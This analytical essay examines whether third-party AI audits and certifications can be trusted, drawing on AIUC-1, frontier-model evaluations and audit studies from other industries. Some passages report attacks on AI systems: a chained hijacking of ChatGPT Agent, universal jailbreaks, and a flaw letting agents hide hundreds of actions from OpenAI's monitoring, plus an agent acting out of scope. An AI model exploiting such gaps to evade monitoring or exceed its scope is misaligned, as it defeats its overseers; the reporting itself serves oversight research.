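2. They kept the findings that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211.
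3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, which 179 findings met.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a company response. To count, it had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding.

They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, which leaves 25 with one.

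The fourth step counts a fix as a response only if the company announces it and mentions the outside report. Companies may omit either for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to draw attention to a weakness or having received several reports of the same one. So 14% is better read as a minimum for how often companies responded than as an estimate. The true share could be much higher, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

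If an outside report shows that prompts can get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the developer never mentions the report again, a buyer has to assume that the weakness remains or pay for a new test. A documented response still leaves some doubt, because it is the developer's own account and a fix can fail.

Governments and other policymakers responded somewhat more often than companies, though the two counts use different totals. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

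Some outside findings have led to repairs. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. Testers working through a fixed list would probably have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless. OpenAI presents the collaboration as an example of outside testing that helped it find and fix vulnerabilities.

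METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each used one researcher, and they had access to internal code and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. They could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and OpenAI was entitled to redact sensitive information. The news came out on 22 October, after the period that Casper and colleagues studied.

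Both cases involve security flaws, which are easier to fix than a tendency to overstep. An engineer can close a gap in the code and check that the old attack no longer works. Training a model to stay in scope might fix the cases in the report but leave similar ones unfixed, as some attempts to repair off-topic answers did.

Evidence of a broader effect is weaker. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safety rules on almost any subject. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (December 2025) reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI works with developers on these defences, so its tests may well have contributed. But developers had their own reasons to improve them, and no comparison shows what would have happened without AISI. Every system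 it tested was still vulnerable, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI also changed its own practice after the July incident. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these cyber tests. AISI is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a solution within its limits. It plans to have METR review the incident independently.

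The incidents of 2026 may have led to more change than the outside evaluations did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since given four outside organisations deeper access to its models and systems. California sued the company in the same week. The state's attorney general alleged, in a claim not yet tested in court, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

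Casper and colleagues compared these evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and concluded that AI evaluation needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. Commercial certification already has some of these procedures. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must track fixes for any problems the quarterly tests find, and AIUC can refuse to certify an agent with serious problems. An audit of the bank's assistant is much shallower than AISI's work on Astra, but a failure it finds may be more likely to lead to a verified fix.

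## Can an assessor chosen and paid by the vendor be relied on?

The vendor of the bank's assistant chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor would like to be hired again next year. The bank relies on the result without paying for it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many other audit markets work this way, including those for company accounts, food safety and timber.

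There are sensible reasons to let the vendor choose and pay the auditor. One audit can serve all of a vendor's customers. If a single bank paid for it, competing banks would benefit for free, so each bank would prefer to wait for another to pay. An auditor also has a reputation to protect. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its other clients. But the consequences aren't always so severe. The policy researcher Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

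### Bias without fraud

An assessor can favour a client without writing anything false, most easily through the scope of the audit. The cybersecurity executive Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. A vendor might submit the bank's assistant with refunds switched off because the refund tool isn't finished. The report would be accurate, but it wouldn't cover the assistant with refunds that the bank switches on in the spring.

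Writing 5,000 varied questions costs an assessor far more than writing 50 templates and filling in each a hundred ways, and the extra work can only turn up problems for the vendor. The assessor can advertise 5,000 tests either way, though a buyer learns far less from the templates. Vendors who choose on price will therefore hire the less careful assessor.

The assessor also has to decide how to count borderline results. Suppose the assistant replies that it can't give medical advice, but that people on blood thinners usually avoid ibuprofen and she should ask a pharmacist. A reasonable person could call that a refusal or an answer. If 3,000 independent tests produce six such replies and no clear failures, the 95% upper bound is 0.1% if the assessor counts all six as refusals and about 0.39% if they count as answers. That choice therefore determines whether the assistant meets the bank's tolerance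 of 0.1%.

Even impartial assessors can produce a biased result if the vendor can choose which assessor's result to publish. Suppose a system has a serious flaw, and each of three assessors independently has a 30% chance of missing it. A vendor who hires all three in private and publishes only the best result will get a pass about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give the top rating would have lost market share at once, whereas the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened an agency's survival.

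Bad ratings could also have come from honest mistakes about the housing market, so the history alone doesn't prove that the fees were to blame. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that help separate these explanations. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these bundled securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades, so better judgement was available within the same firm. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its judgement.

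### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest causal evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

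Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random, for two years:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
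- **Payment:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

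The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. The auditors apparently made up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

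The following table compares the study's estimates across all pollutants. The last row assumes auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, so it is an upper limit on how much a buyer could have trusted a pass.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, by audit report | 85% | 67% |
| Passes that were genuine, at most | 66% | 92% |

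Under the usual system, a reading had a 56% chance of really being within the limit, and a passing report raised that to at most 66%, so the audit gave the regulator very little information. Changes to this system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at the plants where they were assigned at random and paid centrally. The change in incentives therefore affected how firms reported, and the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new scheme.

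About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the changed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, and capping a few extremely high readings at control plants shrinks the estimated average reduction to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations. Better audits helped here because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

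Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's auditors were often inventing numbers in a market that everyone involved considered unreliable, while an AI assessor who runs automated tests at least leaves a record of them. I would therefore not expect 29% of AI audit results to be false. But the same basic lesson applies to AI audits, because a system with certified auditors, rotation and penalties can still fail when the audited companies choose and pay their auditors.

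### What predicts the findings of factory auditors

Many Western brands require audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. According to a 2021 summary of the study, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

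This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the auditors at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a factory may have improved since the team's last visit. But the pattern fits the Gujarat results, and some of the influences it includes are not financial. A buyer of an AI audit could reasonably ask who did the testing and how often they had tested that vendor before. Under AIUC-1, the same organisation tests the agent every quarter.

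### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser reports security researcher Zack Korman's view that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser himself compares it to companies paying for their own credit ratings. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, by contrast, come from certification bodies that a separate organisation accredits.

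According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC also helps the vendor fix gaps found in the initial assessment, including in the technical implementation, before running the tests. If AIUC advised the vendor on its medical filter, a failed test would reflect partly on AIUC's advice. The accredited auditors face a stricter rule. According to a service listing on AWS (2026), an organisation auditing against AIUC-1 cannot also provide preparatory services, and Schellman describes itself as an assessor only.

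AIUC's testing is still third-party by the usual definition, because AIUC neither builds the bank's assistant nor buys it. It has no reason to hide a bug out of pride in the product. But a third party can still gain from a pass, and AIUC does, since a standard that few agents could pass would attract few customers.

One advantage of combining the roles, which critics tend to overlook, is that a vendor can't shop around for an easier tester within the scheme, because AIUC runs all the technical tests. The vendor can choose only who audits its policies and controls. That choice is growing. The listing showed one accredited auditor in February 2026, but BSI now offers the controls audit too, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Zeltser warns that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The same competition could affect how closely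 an AIUC-1 auditor reads the vendor's logs, though it shouldn't change how many disguised questions AIUC sends.

### How much of a loss falls on AIUC

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, argues more broadly that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk, and compares AIUC to the independent bodies that crash-test cars. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an older precedent. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection organisations.

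The argument is serious because rating agencies didn't insure the securities they rated, but its strength depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, cites media reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner insurer, reportedly Beazley in at least one case, issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC sets the price, arranges the cover and earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are.

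As an example with invented rates, suppose customers pay $10 million in premiums, and AIUC keeps 15% as a basic commission plus 10% of whatever the insurer has left after commission and claims. With $6 million in claims, the insurer has $2.5 million left, and AIUC receives $250,000 of it. Another $1 million in claims would cost AIUC $100,000 and the insurer $900,000. If claims rose from $6 million to $30 million, AIUC would lose the whole $250,000, about 1% of the extra $24 million in claims, but keep its basic commission of $1.5 million.

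AIUC could lose much more in the long run if the insurer ended the partnership. The insurer bears most of the loss, so it also has good reason to check AIUC's work. In similar arrangements at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, insurers keep the right to audit the underwriting decisions of the firms that act for them, according to AgentInsured's *Lloyd's London market AI insurance capacity 2026*, a weak source. Such audits, if done well, would be the part of the scheme most like Gujarat's back-checks. AIUC's argument is therefore strongest when it relies more on the insurer's potential losses than on AIUC's own.

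This discipline would not apply to some failures. Mindgard says companies may buy the insurance after certification, so an uninsured agent's failures cost the insurer nothing. The insurer also pays only for losses that lead to claims. A refund of £500 instead of £50 might lead to one, but a correct answer about ibuprofen won't, even if it clearly breaks the bank's instructions. And an insurer can profit from a risky agent by charging more. AIUC told Insurance Journal that it ties the price and availability of cover to audit results, which gives it a reason to measure risk accurately. But the bank sees the certificate and not the premium. If the vendor would disclose the price and terms of its cover, the bank might learn more from them than from the pass.

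### Money and access at the frontier

Most evaluators of frontier models are small non-profits, and the companies they assess are among the richest in the world. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power between them, with no uniform rules. Koivula and Tlaie write that an evaluator can become dependent on a developer through regular contracts, shares that staff still hold from earlier jobs there, and the hope of working there later. Philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it unpredictable and too small.

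Undisclosed vendor funding has already been a problem for one AI benchmark. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, under an agreement that kept OpenAI's support secret until the company announced its o3 model in December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions before it announced a record score of 25.2%, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was accurate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. The arrangement may not have changed the score, but readers couldn't take it into account because they didn't know about it.

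Depending on the vendor for access can matter as much as depending on it for money. An assessor of the bank's assistant could, if necessary, open an account and question it like any other customer, but evaluators who want to study a model in training need the developer's permission and its staff's help. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what the company called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account and said that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

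The public statements don't show who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if staff now hesitate to answer their questions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes some of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce, another non-profit, can't publish results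 on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

These terms protect evaluators from the most blatant kind of pressure, and the right to disclose a refusal is valuable. But the developer still has a large say over what evaluators examine, which can bias the results even if no one alters a finding. The three dismissed researchers argue that this structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. So far, dependence on access seems to limit what evaluators publish more than what they find. For example, METR and Redwood Research found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring but could release only a summary of their report.

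Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. Assessors' fees would then not depend on their findings, much as with the central fund in Gujarat, but assessors would still need developers to give them access.

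### Scholl and Freedman on licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license independent verification organisations. As Scholl describes the proposal, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes, and developers could choose a licensed verifier to certify that they met the standards. Certified developers would be partly protected from liability. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the standards. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" about a system's safety from political decisions about what to do with them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also favours licensed verifiers, on the grounds that insurers need reliable information to price AI risks.

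Scholl expects verifiers to compete by offering the minimum checks the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible. He points out that credit rating agencies inflated ratings even though they had government approval. A verifier's main sanction would be to refuse certification, but it would then lose a client. Assigning verifiers at random would remove the incentive to please developers, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

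The Gujarat experiment suggests that this last choice is less stark than Scholl makes it. Auditors there could no longer compete for clients by pleasing the plants, but they could compete on accuracy, because those among the most accurate earned 50% more per audit. The scheme worked because someone else could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant.

A second assessor could do much the same for the bank's assistant by sending new out-of-scope questions to the same configuration and comparing the failure rates. Freedman's proposal looks most workable for products like this, where failures are frequent enough to count and a lenient verifier would soon be noticed. Scoring a verifier's accuracy is much harder when it is judging whether a frontier model would cause a catastrophe. If the verifier is wrong, it may be years before anyone finds out, and it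 will already have been paid, as the rating agencies were.

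## Do certified organisations and products fail less often?

If the bank can choose between a certified assistant and an uncertified one, it wants to know whether the certified one is less likely to discuss ibuprofen or refund £500 instead of £50. Other fields have used inspections and certificates for much longer, and researchers have counted the injuries, insurance claims and dishonest websites. Some schemes reduced failures or predicted who would have them, but websites with one well-known seal were more likely to be dishonest than those without it.

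### When a pass raises confidence

A certificate is informative only if sound systems get it more often than unsound ones. Say that the bank calls an agent sound if it answers no more than 0.1% of out-of-scope requests, and that before seeing any certificate it gives the agent a 50% chance of being sound. Bayes' rule then gives the probability after a pass:

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) P(sound) / [P(pass | sound) P(sound) + P(pass | unsound) P(unsound)]

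Suppose the bank is 50% confident that an agent is sound before the audit, and that sound agents pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%. A pass then raises the bank's confidence to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.30), or 61%. If unsound agents pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.05), or 90%. These pass rates are invented, but they show that an audit can pass nearly all sound agents and still be weak evidence of soundness if it also passes many unsound ones.

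Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives from this rule that a certificate raises confidence exactly when certified organisations are sound more often than uncertified ones. So a researcher who can measure soundness in some other way can compare the two groups without knowing how the audit works.

The comparison also depends on which vendors apply, which the audit doesn't control. Suppose 20% of vendors with sound agents apply for a certificate, along with 40% of vendors with unsound ones, who have more need to reassure their customers. With the lenient audit, 19% of sound agents and 24% of unsound ones are certified, so a certificate should lower the bank's confidence that an agent is sound from 50% to 44%. With the strict audit, the figures are 19% and 4%, and a certificate raises that confidence to 83%. A strict audit can therefore make up for a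 bad pool of applicants, but a lenient one may not.

### Selection, improvement and prediction

Selection, improvement and prediction are easy to confuse. Selection is the difference between organisations that seek a certificate and those that don't. Improvement is any change the certification process causes, such as a vendor repairing a filter before the audit. Prediction is whether certified organisations fail less often, for whatever reason.

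A bank choosing between two assistants mainly needs to predict which will fail less often. If careful vendors are the ones that apply for certification, the certificate is a useful guide even if the audit changed nothing. But if every bank starts to demand a certificate, careless vendors will apply too, and any advantage that came from selection will disappear. The certificate will then be useful only to the extent that the audit improves assistants or rejects unsound ones.

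A regulator or insurer considering whether to require certificates therefore needs evidence that certification improves organisations, which is harder to get. This requires comparing organisations that were alike before any were examined, and the best way to do that is to choose at random which ones to examine.

### Improvement after workplace inspections

Some of the best evidence comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator chose some firms for inspection at random. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms could make inspections appear to cause injuries.

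*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injuries fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fall by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals reach down to about 2% for injuries and 8% for costs, so the true effects could be much smaller. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or firms' chances of survival.

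Although the inspections were random, the study was not a full randomised experiment. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which is reassuring, but inspectors had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they inspected. The department rates the causal evidence as moderate.

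The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work over four years. If being chosen had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time.

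That 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and inspectors also visited 24% of the others within the next three years. Adjusting for the chosen workplaces that were not inspected raises the estimate to 4%. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger effect for the programme, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most.

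These were government inspections, and no workplace applied for one, paid for it or got a certificate to show to customers. The studies are evidence that an outsider's visit can make a workplace safer, at least when the outsider has the power to enforce the rules, but a buyer can't use them to judge whether a certified supplier is safer than an uncertified one.

The size of the effect also matters. A 9% improvement would cut the bank's stray answers from ten a month to about nine, a difference too small to notice. Repairs to an AI agent can have much larger effects, as the short reminder did for Llama-3.3, but those effects may not last for years as the improvement at the inspected workplaces did.

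### Fewer insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for basic protections against common cyberattacks, such as keeping software up to date and controlling who can access accounts. In a speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance than those without a certificate. The government later said in a press release that certified organisations made 92% fewer claims, "proving it works".

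The second wording is misleading if it refers to the total number of claims. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. If certified and uncertified organisations were equally likely to have insurance and to claim on it, the certified ones would still make over 99% fewer claims because there are so few of them. The figure is impressive only as a rate per insured organisation, which is presumably what Clark meant.

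On that reading, certified organisations make insurance claims about one-twelfth as often as others. That would make the certificate an excellent predictor of claims, and an insurer could reasonably offer a discount for it without knowing why certified organisations claim less. But the difference doesn't show that certification prevents 92% of claims, because fewer than 1% of eligible organisations have volunteered for it, and those that did probably took more care over security to begin with. They may also differ from the rest in size, industry and the kind of insurance they buy.

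Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If certification had no effect, the volunteers would already have been about 12 times less likely to claim. If they were already four times less likely, certification would have to account for a further factor of about three. Nobody can tell from the 92% alone how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from certification. A government that made the scheme compulsory should expect claims to fall by less than 92%.

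Clark also said organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through those suppliers. The bank would be doing something close to this, although an organisation that imposes such a rule probably manages its suppliers more carefully in other ways.

If some of the effect is real, it supports auditing for known failures. Many cyberattacks exploit the few weaknesses that the scheme covers, so even a short, predictable checklist can prevent a lot of harm. Testing models on plain off-topic questions may help in the same way, because some models from large developers have failed even those.

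### Websites with a privacy seal

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. Edelman examined whether these sites deserved more trust than others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each program a site offered and scanned for spyware.

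Edelman compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. He made the same comparison for a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competing scheme with stricter entry requirements.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
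| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

An untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who saw the seal should have become slightly more suspicious. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy. The BBBOnLine seal looks better, but that result is based on only three untrustworthy sites. If sites with that seal had been no better than others, the expected number of untrustworthy ones would have been about seven, with about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer.

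The main confound is that TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated commercial sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a simple page can. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the negative association shrank by nearly half but remained statistically significant. SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe did not forbid, such as sending users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

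In partial defence of TRUSTe, SiteAdvisor's tests differed from the seal's rules, and TRUSTe never promised that its members didn't send junk mail. But visitors seem to have treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and Edelman chose outcomes that they cared about. A buyer of an AI agent could make the same mistake by taking a certificate for the whole agent as proof that it refuses disguised medical questions.

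TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings. It replied that, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a site can improve to earn certification and still be worse than average.

The 12% rejection rate also limits how informative the seal could have been. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an applicant is sound given a pass is at most the prior probability divided by the pass rate. If half the applicants were sound and 88% passed, a pass could raise that probability from 50% to at most 57% (0.50/0.88). A buyer could ask what share of applicants fail an AI certification. AIUC helps vendors close gaps before it certifies them, so few may fail outright, and the certificate's value would then depend mostly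 on whether the repairs worked.

TRUSTe also did little to remove bad members. Edelman found that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require a change at a member site. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained, and the New York attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people.

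Edelman suggests that a seal like this can survive if people are slow to learn that it means little. The first members are good companies that give the seal its reputation, and worse companies then pay to share in it. Judged by their later behaviour, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The first companies to have their AI agents certified may also be unusually careful, so good results from them would not guarantee that the certificate will mean as much in five years.

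### Breaches and suspect reports

Critics of certification often point to companies that passed an audit and then had a disaster. The American retailer Target, for example, said it had been certified under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing card details from its checkouts.

Cases like this show that a certificate isn't a guarantee, but not whether certified companies do better or worse than others. If 10 of 1,000 certified retailers have a breach in a year and 30 of 1,000 uncertified ones do, the certificate is a good predictor, even though there are still ten breaches at certified retailers for newspapers to report. A fair test must also include the certified companies that had no breach and a comparable group without certificates.

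A customer who has only a certificate to go on can't tell whether the company has stopped complying since its assessment. When a certified company suffers a breach, defenders of the standard sometimes say this must have happened, and they may well be right.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver raised a more basic doubt about SOC 2 reports, which give an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that helps companies obtain these reports, of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending the certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the claim that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended.

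Delve denies this, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations remain unproven. In *The Delve Scandal*, published on Mondaq, lawyers write that nobody can tell how widespread such practices are, but they suspect that they are not the norm.

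Even a small share of worthless reports would matter if buyers couldn't identify them. Unsound systems pass the strict audit described earlier 10% of the time. If one report in ten came from an auditor who approves everyone, unsound systems would pass 19% of the time overall, and a pass would raise a buyer's confidence that a system is sound from 50% to 83% instead of 90%. This would also hurt honest auditors and their clients, because their reports would look the same as the worthless ones.

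The allegations don't show whether companies with genuine SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches. Finding out would require the kind of comparison Edelman made for websites.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

AI has a short record of compulsory audits. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, but the law sets no pass mark.

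In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for audit reports and notices to applicants on employers' websites, as a job applicant would. The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer in autumn 2023. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The 95% of employers with no report did not necessarily break the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, since it applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call null compliance. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers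 that hire graduates of one university, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

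Selective publication can make almost any scheme look good. If half of all tools had a ratio below 0.8, and employers published every favourable audit but only one in 20 unfavourable ones, about 95% of published audits would be favourable. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help an applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing may seem small or unlikely.

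Enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

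The online guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a weak source, reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one. If that is right, a company the city had cleared was hardly more likely to be complying than one nobody had checked. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

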